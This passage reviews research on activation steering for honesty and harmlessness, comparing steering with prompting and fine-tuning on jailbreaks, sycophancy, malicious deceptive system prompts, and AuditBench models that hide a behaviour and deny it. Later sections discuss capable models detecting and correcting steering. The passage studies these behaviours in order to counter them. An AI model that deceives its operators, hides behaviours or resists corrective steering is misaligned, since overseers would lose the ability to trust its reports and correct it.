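The size of the benefit depends on the type of attack. To match the original model's protection on the jailbreak benchmark, the trained model needs a strength of only 0.5 and loses 0.1 points on MT-Bench instead of 1.9. To match it against prefill attacks, the trained model needs 0.75 and still loses 1.4 points. The prefill test has only 50 requests, so its percentages are imprecise. The jailbreak scores may overstate the original model's safety at 0.75, because the researchers told the judge to count nonsense as harmless.

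Stickland and colleagues report that their best method prevented 44% of jailbreaks while reducing MT-Bench by only 1.5%. That method combines KL-then-steer with fine-tuning for harmlessness, and no setting in their tables has both figures. The closest two combinations are:

- 33% fewer successful attacks, with an MT-Bench score of 6.30
- 48% fewer, with a score of 6.10

The larger of the two fine-tuning runs achieved a 30% reduction without steering and kept the MT-Bench score at 6.43, so fine-tuning probably accounts for most of the main result.

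The same trained model also did well on a task closer to honesty. The researchers took TruthfulQA questions, added a randomly chosen answer as the user's suggestion, and steered against sycophancy. At a strength of 1, the original model chose the suggested answer 41% of the time, down from 71% without steering. The trained model chose it 35% of the time, answered more questions correctly (41% against 37%) and scored higher on MT-Bench (6.61 against 6.45). The models were not compared at equal steering effects, but the trained model had both the larger effect and the smaller loss of capability. At a strength of 1.5, the trained model also lost some helpfulness, and its MT-Bench score fell to 6.24.

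Training requests need to be chosen more carefully for honesty. A deceptive model might answer even an ordinary question, such as "Did the tests pass?", falsely. If the training data contain many such questions, the model may learn to ignore an honesty vector in the conversations where the operator needs it.

Another approach uses the vector only during fine-tuning. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that encouraged evil behaviour, sycophancy or hallucination, and steered them toward the unwanted trait during training. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fitting the data requires less change to the weights in that direction. When the researchers then removed the vector, the models showed less of the trait than after normal fine-tuning.

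Applying the vector during fine-tuning preserved MMLU accuracy better than steering against the trait afterwards. It also avoids disturbing the model while it answers, because no vector is in use then. The tests on sycophancy and hallucination are relevant to truthfulness, although neither measures whether a model hides what it knows. The method also has to be set up before fine-tuning, so it can't correct a model that a malicious prompt has turned dishonest.

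### A case where steering improved mathematics

In November 2026, a widely discussed experiment showed that steering can raise benchmark scores. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics by editing its weights without training. Qwen often gets stuck repeating the same lines of reasoning. Astra identified the problem and changed 0.016% of the weights. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, gives the results:

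| | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval (instructions) | Replies that hit the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 7.9% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| After the edit | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

Although Astra edited weights, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the edit is equivalent to activation steering. It pushes the residual stream along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations:

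h' = h + (w·a)u

Here u is the direction associated with looping, a is the list of activations inside the feed-forward network, and w contains one number for each activation.

Astra found u much as other researchers find honesty vectors. It wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning, and took u to be the difference between the average activations of the two versions. In each of two layers, it then chose the 64 units that pushed most strongly toward looping, and reversed and amplified their effect along u. As a result, the more active those units are, the more strongly they push the edited model away from looping.

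The direction of the edits mattered. In an earlier trial on practice problems, editing all the units in the two layers along u raised accuracy from about 9% to between 33% and 48%, depending on the strength of the edit. With a random direction, accuracy reached 12.5%.

Barry showed how to choose w more systematically. He labelled tokens from Qwen's own replies as looping or productive, then used linear programming to find the w with the smallest total size that meets two requirements as nearly as possible:

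- every looping token moves at least a distance δ away from looping
- every productive token moves at most a distance ε

In Barry's own test, an edit that used Astra's direction but changed an eighth as many weights matched Astra's edit on MATH-500, scoring 51.7% against 50.9%. Its limit on productive tokens serves the same purpose as AlphaSteer's constraint on benign activations. An operator could set the same two requirements for dishonest and honest tokens, but Barry's experiments cover only looping.

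Steering may not need to scale the added vector to the activations. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained small edits to the same model that acted like constant vectors, and adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model worked as well as one of these edits. With replies limited to 4,096 tokens, the trained edits raised MATH-500 accuracy from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%.

None of these edits seems to have taught Qwen new mathematics. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model already scores 44% to 52% on MATH-500 with its long-form reasoning mode off, which is the default setting. Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, and raised its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

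The experiment is therefore good evidence that strong steering can leave existing skills usable, but weak evidence that honesty steering would do no damage. The target behaviour was finishing the reasoning, which also raises the maths score, so a gain of 40 points could easily hide a loss of two or three points elsewhere. A more informative test would compare the edited and unedited models with reasoning mode switched off, because there would be few loops to fix and any damage from the edit would be visible.

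## When prompting or fine-tuning does the job better

Switching off Qwen's long-form reasoning works about as well as Astra's edit. Steering toward honesty or harmlessness also has simpler alternatives, such as asking for the behaviour in the prompt or fine-tuning the model on examples of it. Steering is worth using only where these methods can't produce the same effect with less damage to capability and coherence.

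### Asking for the behaviour

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and several steering methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. The benchmark's combined score is the harmonic mean of a judge's ratings, from 0 to 2, for concept, instruction-following and fluency:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

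A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any scale makes the whole score zero, so steering can't score well by producing the concept in ruined text. The researchers chose each steering strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. Prompting still did best, followed by fine-tuning. ReFT-r1, which trains its vector, came close, but the other steering methods, including the difference of means, did not.

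Steering with components from sparse autoencoders was not competitive either. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-70B answered 87% of MMLU questions correctly with a simple prompt and 73% with this kind of steering. Poor choice of components may be part of the problem. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the components better, which brought steering close to the *AxBench* score of LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning.

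The *AxBench* concepts include topics such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which a model will readily discuss when asked, and this favours prompting. The benchmark doesn't cover prompts that also contain an instruction to do the opposite.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, report a much larger loss of quality. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to deceiving the user, and compared this with prompts that simply described the persona. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, one of which was the same Llama model and the other a GPT-4 model. How well steering produced the behaviour itself depended on the kind of behaviour:

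| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas such as pirates or athletes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched prompting on general dispositions but did far worse when the model had to recall facts about a person or role. Honesty is closer to a disposition, so the first two rows are more relevant. But the vectors for misaligned behaviour made the model more deceptive or sycophantic. Safety training makes a model somewhat resistant to prompts for deception, and it should be less resistant to prompts for honesty, so prompting might compare better if the target were honesty.

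The coherence figure probably overstates the damage a careful operator would see. Bas and Novak steered only at layer 15, tried strengths from 1 to 20, and set no minimum for coherence. They report quality across all trials, including those at high strengths, where coherence approached zero. If coherence stayed at 88, with no harm done, in half of the trials and fell to 10 in the other half, the average would be 49. The behaviour scores may also come from better settings than the coherence scores do, since an average of 90.8 is hard to explain if it includes strengths at which the trait had faded. The paper lists fine-tuning as a third method but gives no results for it.

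*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) comes closer to comparing methods at equal effect. It tested prompting and steering as ways to change the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries in 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries. Steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models and about equal control in large ones.

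In the smallest Llama model, for example, the sentiment score was −0.08 with a neutral prompt. A prompt that asked for optimism raised it to 0.27, steering at strength 1 raised it to 0.20, and steering at strength 2 raised it to 0.79. Steering could raise the score more than the prompt did, but strengths above 2 substantially degraded the text in every model. The summaries first contained invented facts that suited the requested sentiment, and then repeated the same words. Invented facts would be an especially bad side effect of honesty steering, where they could be false confessions.

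Combining prompting with steering worked best at moderate steering strengths. In Gemma 3 12B, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by 0.5 in either direction. With a matching prompt, a strength of 0.5 was enough. If the loss is quadratic in strength, cutting the strength to a third cuts the loss to a ninth. The benefit shrank at higher strengths, where an operator would need it most. Even so, an operator who controls the prompt should ask for honesty there first and steer only if the model still falls short.

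### Direct comparisons on honesty

Chinese developers train their models to avoid certain political topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly anyway, so they must hold some of the facts. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used 90 questions on such topics to compare ways of getting truthful answers from two Qwen3 models. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness:

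| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42.8 | 17.2 |
| System prompt asking for honesty or accuracy | 52.3 | 19.8 |
| Prompt with 16 truthful answers to other questions | 66.1 | 25.8 |
| Steering | 59.5 | 25.9 |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honesty | 52.0 | 40.2 |

In the larger model, the prompt with examples beat steering, which beat both fine-tuning and the single instruction. In the smaller model, fine-tuning did far better than every other method in the table. The best method therefore depends on the model, and a single instruction is too weak a baseline to represent prompting.

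Some of these gains have little to do with honesty. Filling the prompt with ordinary chat also made the answers more truthful, and so did fine-tuning on a standard chat dataset, perhaps because both weaken the effect of the censorship training. The scores also don't measure how each method affected the model's other abilities.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues found that honesty steering did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning in *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection Techniques on a Diverse Suite of Dishonest Models*, which Anthropic published in November 2025. They tested 32 models with different forms of dishonesty. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honesty raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts raised it to 65%.

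Herbster and colleagues dispute this conclusion, and the one from *AxBench*, in *Restoring Model Alignment via Honesty Activation Steering*. They attribute much of the gap to poor contrasting examples and steering at the wrong layer. Their steering cut dishonesty on MASK by about 60%, and they estimate that Wang's steering cut it by about 15%. On the same scale, Wang's fine-tuning cut dishonesty by about a third, and fine-tuning combined with prompts cut it by about half. But these figures come from different models and tests, so they can't show which method is best.

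AuditBench provides a closer comparison. Its models have a hidden behaviour that they deny when asked, and an investigating agent tries to uncover it. With the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool, the agent succeeded in 35% to 39% of cases, slightly less often than without steering. With Herbster and colleagues' vector, it succeeded in 83% to 91% of cases on the same models. A poor vector can therefore make steering look useless. The new tool used different examples and a different layer, and it steered selectively, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

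Casademunt and colleagues tried one vector built from a single pair of replies, a method they took from Wang, and another built from 306 pairs. The two performed similarly, so using more pairs isn't enough by itself to improve the results. In the larger set, though, both halves of a pair contain the same reply, and only the instruction before it differs. Herbster and colleagues instead contrasted honest and dishonest replies that the model wrote itself. They also tested every layer, while Casademunt and colleagues tested two. Either difference could explain Herbster and colleagues' stronger results.

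The reply therefore makes a good case that Wang's experiments underestimated steering. But it doesn't show that steering beats fine-tuning, because its tests compare steered models only with unsteered ones, not with models fine-tuned for honesty.

### What fine-tuning costs

Fine-tuning can also use a steering vector as its target. In 2024, *Representation Tuning* described training Llama-2-13B so that its activations lined up with honesty vectors. This training had a stronger effect than steering the original model during inference, and the trained model needed no added vector.

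*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025) compared the damage done by weight changes and activation steering at similar effect sizes. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model toward a behaviour and another toward its opposite. They subtracted the second set of weight changes from the first and added the difference to the model's weights. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* reports that this raised the share of correct answers under misleading cues from 66% to 76% without lowering ordinary accuracy. Activation steering lowered performance for a similar effect. Scaling up the weight changes also damages performance, along a curve of the same shape as for activation steering.

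Fine-tuning for harmlessness can still make a model refuse many harmless requests. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to give the same reply to a harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it. The attack success rate fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the share of harmless requests that sound dangerous and that the model still answered fell from 95% to about 75%. With steering, an operator can undo such a loss for one group of users by lowering a coefficient, but after fine-tuning the operator has to serve a second version of the model or train it again.

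Steering has practical advantages over fine-tuning. An operator can change its strength from one conversation to the next, or switch it off for fiction and role-play. Steering with a difference-of-means vector is also quicker to try when a fault appears after release, because it needs no training run. An operator can also adjust the strength of a weight difference between two fine-tuned copies of a model, but producing that difference takes two training runs.

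Steering requires access to the model's activations. A customer who uses a model through a closed interface can write a prompt, and sometimes request fine-tuning, but can't add a steering vector unless the provider offers that option.

### When the prompt itself asks for deception

Prompting loses much of its advantage when someone else controls the prompt. The model then has one instruction to be honest and another to lie, and it may follow either. A steering vector acts after the model has processed both. When the system prompt was malicious, Herbster and colleagues' steering raised honesty scores from about 23 out of 100 to between 62 and 77. Glover likewise reports in *Caught and Corrected* that adding an honesty direction overrode an explicit instruction to deceive.

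In Herbster and colleagues' tests, a model with an aligned system prompt and no steering scored about 93, so removing the malicious prompt works better than steering against it. Fine-tuning is also an option against malicious prompts, since Wang's training examples paired prompts that encouraged deception with honest replies.

Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, compared an honesty vector with an honesty prompt under such pressure, but for a different purpose. They told Gemma-2-2B to manipulate users, for example by implying false credentials or creating artificial urgency, and tested whether a judge model, GPT-4.1, could tell these replies from honest ones. The judge saw each reply next to an alternative from the same model. The measure is AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a random manipulative reply as more manipulative than a random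 honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Alternative shown to the judge | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.846 |
| Another reply to the same prompt | 0.778 |
| Reply to the prompt with a request for honesty added | 0.876 |
| Reply with honesty steering | 0.911 |

The steered alternatives helped more than the prompted ones, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers trained the vector to make an honest reply more likely under a manipulative prompt, while the prompted alternatives used one general sentence asking the model to be objective and honest. A more specific instruction might have narrowed the difference.

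Damage from steering matters less in this use because the steered text is only a comparison sample that no user receives. There was also little sign of damage. Human raters scored the steered replies 3.7 out of 5 for correctness, about the same as replies to a plain question, and the manipulative replies 2.6.

Giving a judge steered alternatives for comparison can worsen its performance. With the smallest version of GPT-4.1 as the judge, they lowered AUROC from 0.813 to 0.730. On sycophancy, the full version scored 0.957 without them and 0.907 with them. An auditor should therefore check on labelled examples that the extra text helps the judge.

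### Whether more capable models will resist

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that the range of useful steering strengths will narrow as models improve. A capable model can detect when its text has gone wrong and correct it, so weak steering fails. Strong steering makes the model incoherent. If the strength needed to prevent this correction exceeds the strength that destroys coherence, steering won't work at any setting.

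The post tests this on Gemma 3 models of several sizes. It asks what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while steering the model with the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk". At increasing steering strengths, it measures how often the model answers "owl" and how many of five simple programming problems it still solves. The smaller models answered "owl" while they could still program, but the larger ones became incoherent first. On two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, the range of strengths that gave the steered answer and left the model able to program also narrowed with size.

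As further evidence about models' awareness of steering, the post reports that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes recovers from it partway through a reply. Models can also weakly detect that someone is steering them, and fine-tuning can strengthen this ability fairly easily.

The bird experiment provides weak evidence about honesty steering. It used one simple vector per question and a very small programming test, and it pushed models to contradict a fact they knew. Larger models may store such facts more redundantly, which would make the facts harder to override even if the models were unaware of the steering. Honesty steering pushes a model toward what it already represents as true, so redundancy should make that steering easier. The experiment is closer to the post's main concern, which is the use of steering to convince a model that it is not being tested.

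Other results suggest that steering can still work in larger models. Braun and colleagues found that larger models stayed coherent at steering strengths that badly damaged smaller ones, and Herbster and colleagues got their honesty gains in Llama-3.3-70B, the same model that can recover from steering. Commenters on the post also point out that steering methods may improve as fast as models do. According to the post's reply, safety would then depend on finding a new method each time an old one fails.

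For every new model, an operator can measure the lowest steering strength that reaches the honesty target and the highest that passes the coherence floor. If the gap between them shrinks from one model to the next, it is better to prepare a fine-tuned alternative before the gap reaches zero.
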